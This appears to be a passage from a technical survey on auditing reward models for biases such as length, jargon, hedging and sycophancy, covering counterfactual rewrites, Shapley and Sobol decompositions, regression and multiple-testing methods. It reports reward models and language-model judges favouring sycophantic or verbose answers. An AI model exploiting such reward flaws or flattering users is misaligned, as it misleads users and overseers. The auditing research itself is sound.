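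The paper gives no sample size for this test, but its printed reviews show the mechanism. One begins "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scores 0.064. The rewriter changed the opening to "Picture being asked by your date", which raised the score to 0.096, and then to "Imagine being asked by your date", which scored 0.095. Across the four printed reviews with planted typos, the single-rewrite estimate averages −0.018 and the double-rewrite estimate averages 0.0001. The double-rewrite average is very close to the correct answer of zero, but two of the four reviews still begin with a vowel after the edit that should have removed it. For example, "Up until the last 20 minutes" became "Until the last 20 minutes". A failed edit can also produce an estimate near zero, so this test can't distinguish it from a successful correction.

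For a larger test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, as a stand-in reward model. Its score measures how positive a film review is. The classifier is very accurate, so they assumed that length has an effect close to zero. They built eleven audit sets from the same source of reviews, each with equal numbers of long and short reviews and equal numbers of positive and negative ones. Only the overlap varied. In the first set, half of the positive reviews were long, and in the last, all of the positive reviews were long and all of the negative ones were short. Each set held a little over 9,000 reviews. (The paper's text gives 9,374, but its table of counts adds up to 9,148.)

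The effect of length estimated by the group comparison grew as the overlap between length and sentiment increased. In the last set, comparing long reviews with short ones was the same as comparing positive reviews with negative ones, so the large estimate reflected the effect of sentiment. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero throughout. This is good evidence that rewriting removes confounding, at least for attributes that are as easy to edit as length.

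A similar test used ArmoRM and 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness and complexity. The researchers expected helpfulness to raise the score but didn't know by how much. They varied how often helpful responses were also complex, which should not have changed the estimate. The group comparison's estimate rose as more of the helpful responses were complex, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite was the steadier of the two. This test is weaker than one with a known answer because a steady estimate can still be wrong.

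### What happened to length bias in real reward models

*RATE* also tested the group comparison against the double rewrite on three open-source reward models. Reward models use different scales, so the paper divides each average difference by the standard deviation of the scores to get Cohen's d.

For FsfairX, the group comparison gave a considerably larger estimate of the effect of length than the double rewrite did. Some of this model's reported length bias may therefore have come from the test data, in which longer responses also differed in other ways. OffsetBias, a second model, was meant to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases, including length. It removed the remaining length effect but also appeared to penalise complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and no complexity penalty. A developer who relied on the group comparison could have overestimated how much length bias there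 was to remove.

The paper also found very different estimates with one rewrite and with two for the effect of length in ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers from an online forum. Across the eight randomly chosen answers it prints, the single-rewrite estimate averages 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate 0.002, though eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate. One answer, a roughly typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. The longer version scored 0.174, and the shortened version of that scored 0.163. Most of the gain probably came from tidier writing, since it remained after the extra length was removed.

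Most plausibly, length bias is real and common, but group comparisons can exaggerate it and its size varies a great deal between reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite on four other reward models, which scored the more verbose version higher in 60.1% of pairs. If length had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. The excess is modest for a sample of 100 questions, and off-target changes such as added jargon may account for part of it.

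### Precision and cost

An attribute effect needs a margin of error. If s is the standard deviation of the individual score differences and n is their number, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

average difference ± 1.96 × s / √n.

With 400 responses, a standard deviation of 2 and an average difference of 0.3, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. The effect is therefore probably positive, but it may not be large. The formula assumes that the differences are independent, so if the audit set has several responses to each prompt, the auditor should first average within prompts and then use the number of prompts as the sample size. An auditor who tests many attributes will also find some apparent effects by chance and has to correct for this. The interval covers only sampling error, so if the rewriter makes the same mistake every time, the interval can be narrow but centred on the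 wrong value.

The double rewrite takes twice as many edits as the single rewrite but is still cheap. *RATE* reports that rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, roughly an eighth of a cent per edit. Human labour is probably the larger expense. The researchers had to read samples and revise their instructions repeatedly, because GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, and it was hard to get safety-trained models to make a response less helpful.

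The paper also cautions that its estimates describe the reward model's scores and do not establish how a language model trained on those scores will behave. Whether a positive effect for length leads the trained model to write longer answers also depends on how easily it can produce longer text and on what else raises the score.

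## Splitting a score into attribute contributions

An attribute effect describes one attribute, but a response can be long, confident and well formatted all at once. An auditor who has measured several effects will want to know whether they add up to the difference between two scores. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four versions of one answer:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 |
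| Longer | 2.0 |
| More confident | 1.5 |
| Longer and more confident | 4.0 |

The version with both attributes scores 3.0 points more than the plain one. One-at-a-time tests on the plain answer give an effect of 1.0 for length and 0.5 for confidence, which explains only 1.5 of those points. The other 1.5 appear only when the answer has both attributes. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the auditor can calculate it from the four scores:

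interaction = r(both) − r(longer) − r(more confident) + r(plain) = 4.0 − 2.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.5.

### When separate effects add up

The separate effects of two attributes sum to their combined effect when each attribute adds the same amount to the score with or without the other. In the example, confidence adds 0.5 to a short answer's score and 2.0 to a long one's, so the effects don't sum this way. They would if the version with both attributes scored 2.5. An interaction can also be negative. If bold text and headings both make an answer look organised, a reward model might score an answer with both only slightly higher than an answer with either one. The separate effects would then sum to more than the combined gain.

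The contributions also depend on the starting point. If an auditor starts with the version that has both attributes and removes one at a time, the score drops by 2.5 for length and 2.0 for confidence. These add up to 4.5, more than the whole gain, because each figure includes the full interaction.

For the same reason, an attribute's average effect depends on the other attributes in the audit set. If half of the responses are confident, the average effect of length is 1.75, but if only one in ten is confident, it is 1.15. Even a method that removes off-target changes, such as *RATE*'s double rewrite, would give these different averages, and both would be correct. Reporting the effect of length separately for confident and hedged responses reveals the interaction. If the generator becomes more confident during training, it will gain more from extra length than the original average implied.

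Whether effects add up also depends on whether they are measured in scores or in win rates. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, score differences of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 correspond to preference probabilities of 73%, 62% and 82%. The first two score differences add up to the third, but the first two probabilities exceed 50% by a total of 35 percentage points, while the third exceeds it by 32. An auditor who looks for interactions in win rates can therefore find one that does not exist in the scores.

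To measure interactions, the auditor has to score combinations of attributes. A full factorial design includes every combination. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used one to study sycophancy, though it varied the prompts rather than the responses. It crossed five subject areas, seven ways of pressing a model to agree, two levels of stakes and three levels of user openness. This gave 210 combinations, each with 14 to 16 test prompts. The user's openness predicted the severity of sycophancy better than any of the other three factors.

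### Dividing a gain with Shapley values

A developer may want one number for each attribute, with the numbers adding up to the total gain in score. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players, have this property. To compute them, the auditor adds the attributes one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one raises the score when added, and averages each attribute's results over all the orders.

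In the example there are two orders. Length adds 1.0 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.75. Confidence adds 0.5 or 2.0, so its value is 1.25. Together they make 3.0. For k attributes, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [r(S ∪ {i}) − r(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of attributes that excludes attribute i, |S| is the number of attributes in S, and r(S) is the score of the version that has exactly those attributes.

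*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out the four conditions that only this formula meets. The values add up to the total, attributes that always contribute equally get equal values, an attribute that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the two games' values. The paper illustrates the formula with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a vote together, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite the difference in size.

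By convention, the formula splits the interaction equally between length and confidence, regardless of the reward model. A second reward model that scored the four versions 1.0, 2.75, 2.25 and 4.0 would have the same Shapley values as the first but no interaction. Making a plain answer longer would raise its score by 1.75 points under the second model but only 1.0 under the first, so an auditor who reports only the Shapley values omits a difference that affects training.

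The values also depend on what "without the attribute" means. Beechey and colleagues point out that most predictive models give no output when some inputs are missing, so researchers have to make assumptions about what it would be. A rewriter has the advantage of producing an actual text without the attribute, but the auditor still has to choose which version to compare against. Confidence may add more to the score when the comparison is a heavily hedged answer than when it is a neutral one.

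Some methods apply Shapley values to pieces of the text. *SCAR* (2025) divides a reward model's score among segments of a response, so that training can reward each segment separately. The parts add up to the score and show where in the text it comes from, but they don't show which attributes produce it, because an attribute such as length doesn't belong to any single segment.

### Dividing the variance with Sobol indices

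Sobol indices instead divide up the variance of the scores across a population of responses. Suppose one fair coin decides whether each response is long and another decides whether it is confident. The four versions are then equally common, and their scores have a mean of 2.125 and a variance of about 1.297.

Long responses average 3.0 and short ones 1.25, so length moves the average by 0.875 in either direction and contributes 0.875² ≈ 0.766 to the variance. Confidence moves it by 0.625 and contributes about 0.391. The remaining 0.141 comes from the interaction between the two. Dividing each contribution by the total variance gives Sobol indices of about 0.59 for length, 0.30 for confidence and 0.11 for the interaction.

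The interaction accounts for half of the 3.0-point gain but only 11% of the variance. The figures for length (0.875) and confidence (0.625) are each averaged over both levels of the other attribute, so both already include part of the interaction.

| Method | Length | Confidence | Interaction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | What does adding only this attribute do to a plain answer? |
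| Shapley values | 1.75 | 1.25 | Split equally | How much of a known gain should each attribute get? |
| Sobol indices | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.11 | How much of the variation in scores comes from each source? |

Sobol indices have two drawbacks for an audit before training. They have no sign, so an attribute that lowers the score can have the same index as one that raises it. They also depend on how common each attribute is. If only one response in 100 were confident, the index for confidence would fall from 0.30 to about 0.06, even though making an answer confident would raise its score by the same amount. A generator can learn to produce a rare attribute, so a small index does not mean the attribute can be safely ignored.

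The attributes must also vary independently. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes that the indices then sum to one and can be read simply as shares of the variance. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that when inputs are correlated, there is no longer a unique way to divide the variance, and an index can't be read as a share. An auditor can make attributes independent by editing them in every combination, but attributes are rarely independent in naturally written responses. One remedy is to apply the Shapley formula to the variance itself. In the coin-toss example, this splits the interaction's 0.11 equally and gives about 0.64 for length and 0.36 for confidence.

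### How the cost grows

With k attributes, one-at-a-time tests need k + 1 versions of each response, while a full factorial design needs 2ᵏ. Ten attributes would require 11 versions or 1,024, and twenty would require 21 or more than a million. At the price *RATE* reported for its edits, a full design for 500 responses would cost roughly $600 with ten attributes and over $600,000 with twenty. Edit quality would probably become a problem before cost did, since a rewriter asked to change ten attributes at once has many chances to change something else.

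Auditors can reduce the cost by assuming that only pairs of attributes interact. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* makes this assumption in its theoretical analysis, where the reward is a sum of terms for single attributes and for pairs. In the running example, with L and C equal to 1 when the attribute is present and 0 otherwise, such a formula is

r = 1.0 + 1.0·L + 0.5·C + 1.5·L·C.

If the auditor changes at most two attributes at a time, ten attributes need only 56 versions and twenty need 211, but this misses any interaction that appears only when three attributes change together.

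*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes how to approximate Shapley values from a random sample of the possible orders. Fifty orders of twenty attributes need at most about 1,000 versions of each response. For Sobol indices, *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) recommends total-order indices, which combine an attribute's own share with every interaction that involves it. In the coin-toss example, these are 0.70 for length and 0.41 for confidence, which add up to more than one because both include the interaction.

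### Regressing scores on measured attributes

Regression avoids rewriting altogether. The auditor measures the attributes of existing responses and finds the weighted sum of those measurements that best predicts the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls the weights the reward model's linear reliance. With Φ for the list of attribute measurements of a response, they are

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ r],

where the averages run over the audit set. E[Φ r] records how strongly each attribute goes with the score, E[ΦΦᵀ] records how strongly the attributes go with one another, and multiplying by the inverse removes the overlap between them. The inverse exists only if no attribute is an exact combination of the others. (Including a constant in Φ allows for a baseline score.)

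*Reward Bias Substitution* stresses that these coefficients depend on the reward model, the chosen attributes and the audit set together. In the running example, suppose the auditor measures only length. If the four versions are equally common, its coefficient is 1.75. If 40% of the audit set is plain, 40% has both attributes and 10% has each one alone, long responses are usually confident and the coefficient rises to 2.5. If instead 10% is plain, 10% has both and 40% has each one alone, long responses are usually hedged and the coefficient falls to 1.0. The reward model is the same in all three cases, but when length and confidence are correlated, the length coefficient also reflects the effect of confidence.

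Measuring confidence as well brings the coefficients back to 1.75 and 1.25 in all three audit sets. They still depend on the mix of versions, because a weighted sum of the two attributes cannot represent their interaction. If 70% of the responses are plain and each of the other three versions makes up 10%, the coefficients fall to about 1.55 and 1.05. Adding a term for L·C would recover all four scores exactly, provided the audit set contained all four versions.

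Correlations between attributes vary this much in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found a rank correlation of 0.18 between response length and the sycophancy score other models assigned. The correlation was 0.55 within prompts that invoked an authority, but −0.16 within prompts that sought praise, where the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. Changing the mixture of prompts could therefore change the coefficients for both attributes even if the reward model stayed the same.

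Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, provide an early application to real reward models. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the conversations in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains 160,800 pairs, for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets of training, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

score = prompt constant + Σ (coefficient × feature) + error.

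The prompt constant accounts for the arbitrary offset that a reward model can have for each prompt. The researchers also dropped any feature that the others predicted with an R² above 0.8, since regression cannot reliably separate its effect from theirs.

Revel and colleagues compared two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained before HH-RLHF was added to the training data and one after. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both models' scores covered a range of about 14 points, so a difference in scale is unlikely to explain these changes. Training appears to have moved the reward towards its target, though the later model still rewarded eloquence.

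The eloquence result calls for caution. When two smaller language models relabelled 1% of the data, they largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness, but some of their eloquence and sentiment labels were uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while preserving their meaning. The later reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three percentage points. Of the five features they tracked, only a change in sentiment made a reversal significantly more likely. This test was small and measured reversals rather than score changes, so it does not contradict the eloquence coefficient, but it does not support it either.

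### Reward models built as sums

Some developers avoid the need for a decomposition afterwards by building the reward model as a sum of named parts. One design gives it several outputs, called heads, each trained on ratings of one attribute. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) writes each head as

rₖ = wₖᵀ f(x, y),

where f is the internal representation that all the heads share and wₖ is the head's own list of weights. ArmoRM has 19 heads, and a further component sets their weights according to the prompt. The auditor can read off how much each head contributed to a given score. However, the heads share a representation, and good responses tend to be good in several ways at once, so the heads' scores tend to rise and fall together. An edit to one attribute can easily move several of them.

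In a rubric-based reward model, a language model grades the response on written criteria, which replace the heads, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, covering behaviours such as overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. They used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust.

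Gaebler and colleagues then built a separate reward for each of three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded a set of candidate responses on the criteria and ranked them by how well they followed the constitution. The researchers chose the weights that made these rankings most probable under an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to lists. The weights therefore describe what each language model favoured when it applied the constitution, which may differ from what the constitution requires.

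For Gemma, the weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. In an ordinary reward model this fault would be hidden, but here it was a single number with the wrong sign. Gaebler and colleagues corrected it by subtracting a penalty:

new reward = old reward − β · σ · (sycophancy grade + performative independence grade),

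where β sets the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the old reward among the candidate responses. "Performative independence" means bending away from the user's view, so the penalty does not encourage a model to disagree for show.

To test the correction, Gaebler and colleagues selected the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned the language models on the selected responses. They then asked the models to rate a piece of writing, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The gap also narrowed for arguments, although the fine-tuning had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grades were imprecise. Refitting the rewards with a rule that undesirable behaviours could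 not have positive weights gave similar results. These experiments selected from a fixed pool of responses, so they don't establish how the reward would hold up under reinforcement learning.

The choice of criteria also limits which biases a reward can learn. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it to the fine-tuned models, while the rubric-based ones mostly did not. The rubric had a criterion for treating men and women differently, but none that recorded which group benefited.

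Because of the same restriction, a sum of separate grades cannot represent interactions between criteria. With one criterion for length and one for confidence, the best-fitting sum misses each of the four scores in the running example by 0.375. Fitting them exactly would take a third criterion, such as "sounds authoritative", that a response met only if it was both longer and more confident. A rubric-based reward can therefore behave differently from the neural reward models that developers already use. On requests where helpfulness conflicted with safety, the rewards fitted to Gemma and Qwen agreed with existing reward models about as well as those models agreed with one another. The reward fitted to GPT-OSS had rank correlations of only 0.35 to 0.45 with the existing models.

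### Whether the parts measure what their names say

Splitting a score into named attributes is useful only if each name matches what is measured. Gaebler and colleagues found that the first sycophancy criterion in their rubric mainly measured praise, which an answer may deserve. They replaced it with a counterfactual test, in which the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, obtains a new response and checks whether the judgement has changed.

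Evidence about the heads of reward models is mostly indirect. Heads are usually trained on people's ratings, which can reflect something other than the attribute they name. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's impressions of responses with measurable features of the text. Perceived factuality was almost unrelated to information density, the feature designed to represent it (a standardised coefficient of 0.01). It was most strongly associated with length, though only weakly (0.09). A head trained on such ratings to score factuality could learn to reward length instead.

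*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined a similar problem inside language models, where researchers had used a statistic to identify "bias heads", attention heads supposedly responsible for social bias. These are unrelated to the output heads of a reward model. The investigators first concluded that the statistic measured response length. The two had a correlation of −0.95, which held up in every further correlational check they could devise, but the first experiment with a direct intervention ruled out the length explanation. The statistic actually tracked which prompt the model had received.

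An auditor can test a reward model's heads by editing one attribute of a response and recording how much each head's score changes. If inserting a factual error barely changes the correctness score, or padding changes it a lot, the correctness head is mislabelled. The results form a table with one row per edit and one column per head, and the largest changes should appear where the edited attribute matches the head's name.

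### Sums over internal components

A score can also be split exactly among the internal components of the reward model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that does this. The language models behind most reward models process text in layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and a part called an MLP, which transforms it. Each part adds its output to a running total, and the final step multiplies that total by a fixed list of weights w to get the score. The multiplication can therefore apply to each output separately:

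r = w·(initial input) + Σ [w·(attention output) + w·(MLP output)] + constant,

where the sum runs over the layers. For a model with 32 layers this gives 65 contributions and a constant, which add up exactly to the score.

The contributions belong to components such as the MLP in the last layer, which a developer cannot ask a rewriter to reduce in a response. They also vary little between responses. In a reward model from the Skywork family and in ArmoRM, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs tested, whether the pairs concerned helpfulness, safety or correctness.

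A large contribution also doesn't mean that the score depends heavily on the component. Nadaf replaced each component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one and measured how far the score moved. On one Skywork pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, at 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP's output moved the score by about 30 points, because every later layer builds on it. Across three pairs for each model, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Contributions showed no sign of predicting effects, though six pairs is a very small sample.

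Nadaf also tried to label directions in the running total with human concepts by comparing the model's internal activity on contrasting texts. Adding the "confidence" direction raised Skywork's score, but adding the "hedging" direction raised it by nearly the same amount. Confidence and hedging are opposites, so the two directions probably share something that neither label describes.

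## Testing a fixed list of attributes

Most audits begin with a list of attributes that earlier reward models have over-rewarded, such as length, lists, flattery and confident phrasing. For each attribute, the auditor makes counterfactual pairs and tests whether the score moves by more than chance would explain. These tests give a definite answer about each listed attribute, but they can't detect unlisted ones, so auditors search for those too.

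### From score changes to a test

In the earlier example of 400 responses, the paired differences in score averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.1 to 0.5. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Whether 0.3 is a large effect depends on the reward model's scale. On the RewardBench 2 test set, preferred responses average about 18 points from one of the reward models in *One Bias After Another* and about 0.5 from another. To compare such models, auditors divide the average difference by a standard deviation:

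paired Cohen's d = average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences.

Here d = 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, and it would stay at 0.15 if the reward model doubled all its scores. (*RATE* divided by the standard deviation of the scores themselves, so its values of d are not comparable with these.) The paired version of d depends on how consistent a change is as well as how big it is. An edit that raises almost every score, by an average of 0.02 points with a standard deviation of 0.01, has a d of 2, but it will rarely change which response scores higher, so an auditor should report the average difference alongside d.

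### What a count of flips misses

Suppose an auditor restyles the responses in six comparisons and records the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the better response winning.

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Confidence after | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Drop | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

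The better response still wins all six comparisons, so accuracy stays at 100% and there are no flips. But confidence falls in every comparison, by 0.10 on average, so a second edit or a slightly stronger competing response could now reverse the order. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores, which a count of flips doesn't measure.

A sign-flipping test measures how likely an average drop this large would be if the edit had no systematic effect. In that case, each change would be as likely to be a rise as a fall. Six changes allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of rises and falls, and only the observed one gives an average drop of at least 0.10, so the p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. With hundreds of comparisons there are too many combinations to list, so the test uses a random sample of them.

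### Testing many attributes at once

At the 5% significance level, a test of an attribute with no effect raises a false alarm one time in 20. Ten independent tests of such attributes have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but it misses many real effects when the list is long.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged attributes, called the false discovery rate, below a chosen level such as 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at or below 0.05 × k / L, where L is the number of tests. The auditor then flags the k attributes with the smallest p-values.

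Suppose the p-values are 0.001 for length, 0.012 for lists, 0.034 for flattery, 0.038 for jargon and 0.20 for vagueness. Their thresholds, in the same order, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Jargon is the last attribute with a p-value below its threshold, so the auditor flags the first four, including flattery, even though its p-value is above its own threshold. Bonferroni would flag only length.

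### Ten scenarios and 26 reward models

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to 26 reward models. Of these, 21 output a score directly, three are language models that judge in words, and two derive a score from a language model's probabilities. The tests used comparisons from RM-Bench altered in ten ways, five of which change the prompt and five the responses. The table shows how many reward models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence on the chat questions, according to the published results.

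| Edit | Part changed | Models affected (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Response | 22 |
| Synonyms for key words | Response | 20 |
| Random web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Random username | Prompt | 12 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Translation with added length and Markdown | Response | 11 |
| Markdown structure | Response | 9 |
| Added length and detail | Response | 4 |
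| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |

Of the 260 tests, 107 showed significant losses, when chance alone would produce about 13. Translation caused the most widespread losses, with an effect size (d) of up to 0.74. The largest effect, 0.91, came from adding Markdown structure to responses scored by the SOLAR model. The reward models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

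The null hypothesis is that the whole distribution of confidence is the same before and after the edit, and the alternative is that it has shifted downwards. In practice, the test statistic is the average paired drop in confidence divided by its standard error. Every comparison therefore contributes, whether or not its preference flips, but rises in half of the comparisons can cancel out equal falls in the other half. A reward model fails a scenario only if the drop is significant and d exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets.

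Zang and colleagues chose a sign-flipping test over the t-test because the changes in confidence were often not normally distributed. To correct for multiple testing, they modified the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure by dividing each threshold by the estimated probability that the edit has no effect. If that probability is a half, the threshold doubles. This helps when real effects are concentrated in one group of edits, as they were here in the response edits.

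The low count for added length does not rule out length bias in these reward models. The paper's definition applies an edit to the whole comparison, so both responses grow longer and a flat bonus for length cancels out. The test measures whether the reward model still scores the better response above the worse one, not how much an attribute changes the score. Likewise, a loss after translation may reflect the model's poor performance in the second language.

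The researchers also tested whether confidence or flips better predicted training results. They used each of ten reward models, five with low measured risk and five with high, to train one generator on clean data and one on perturbed data. GPT-5 judged the two generators' answers while ignoring style. The rank correlation between the loss of confidence and the perturbed generator's win rate was −0.88. For the change in accuracy it was only −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. Choosing models from the two extremes probably inflated the correlation for confidence, but the comparison still supports measuring confidence.

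### Why an effect needs a human baseline

A significant effect shows that the reward model responds to an attribute, but people may like the attribute too. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements, which show how much accounting for people's preferences can change the conclusion.

Reward models greatly overvalued jargon. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is nearly neutral, but people chose it in only 20.9%. Reward models also chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with only 33.7% for people. The reward models' strong preference for lists was close to the human one.

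A reward model could match people's overall rate of choosing an attribute but favour it in the wrong pairs. Reward models and people chose the sycophantic version about equally often, yet they disagreed on roughly 41% of individual pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. Two judges who independently chose jargon at rates of 47.5% and 20.9% would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models had apparently learned nothing about when people welcome technical language.

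This may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind these reward models, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany expertise or detail that people do want. The controlled pairs remove much of that association, and people no longer prefer the response with jargon.

Human votes are also noisy. The published agreement rates imply that the three judges of each pair were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority, compared with 57% for vagueness. Three different judges could easily have reversed some of the length verdicts, so part of the measured disagreement is probably noise. The human rate for length also comes from just 89 pairs, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. The researchers cast the vagueness votes themselves, and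 they knew what they were testing.

Using a language model instead of people as the baseline would save money but could hide a reward model's faults. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three language models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). These models chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. An auditor who used them as the baseline could have passed a reward model that strongly favoured sycophancy.

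Skipping the baseline can also lead a developer to correct a bias that the reward model doesn't have. When the researchers trained the reward models to disfavour each attribute, disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon. It rose by about four or five points for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not been overvaluing on average. Both rises are within the margin of error, but they are in the direction we would expect from overcorrection.

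The human rate is still only a reference point. People chose flattery about half the time, and a developer may reasonably want a reward model that favours it less often. For questions with a known answer, correctness is a firmer standard than human preference.

### Testing against correct answers

*One Bias After Another* uses that standard for most of its tests. It covers four recent reward models, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. The recent models do well on RewardBench 2, while the DeBERTa model scores close to chance.

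The researchers also tried to repair each bias by editing the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers h from which its last step computes the score. They averaged h over texts with the attribute, subtracted the average over texts without it, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

new h = h − α (p·h) p,

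where α = 1 removes that part completely. For example, if h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the new h is (0, 4). A reward model that computes its score as 0.5 times the first number plus the second would lower the score from 5.5 to 4. The method needs no retraining.

In the table, arrows show results before and after removal. The last column counts only questions that the reward model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion.

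| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 points | 43.1% |
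| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 points | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 points | 63.3% |

**Length.** The researchers had a language model write a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length to school mathematics problems, then expand the correct one from an average of 171 words to 477. The DeBERTa model showed the classic length bias. It could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually chose the correct one when that one was longer. After the researchers removed the bias, its accuracy on the long answers fell because it could no longer rely on length to pick the correct one.

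The four recent models had the opposite fault: a longer explanation made them more likely to choose a wrong answer. Yet on RewardBench 2, all four models' scores rose with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. A correlation on ordinary data can therefore have the opposite sign to the effect in a controlled test. The expansions may have introduced confusion or mistakes, which would exaggerate the penalty. Removal narrowed the gap for all four, though not significantly for Skywork Llama.

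**Hedging.** The edit put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the reward models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Removal nearly eliminated the accuracy penalty, but it also weakened the desirable preference for plain correct answers over hedged correct ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the share of questions where Skywork Llama preferred the plain version of a correct answer fell from 99.7% to 65.4% for questions it got right, and from 98.6% to 33.7% for those it got wrong. The preference now depended on whether the model got the question right.

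**Overconfidence.** A related test appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured whether the label each reward model scored highest correlated with that model's own accuracy. Removing the direction completely raised the rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the Ai2 model, probably because the direction also carried useful information. Removing half as much (α = 0.5) avoided these drops.

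The answer-order test moved the correct option within a list in the prompt. On mathematics questions, the DeBERTa model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. Removal cut this to 4.3 points, but Skywork Llama's standard deviation was 7.6 points before removal and 7.7 after. When the options appeared in running text, removal made the order effect slightly worse in a few cases.

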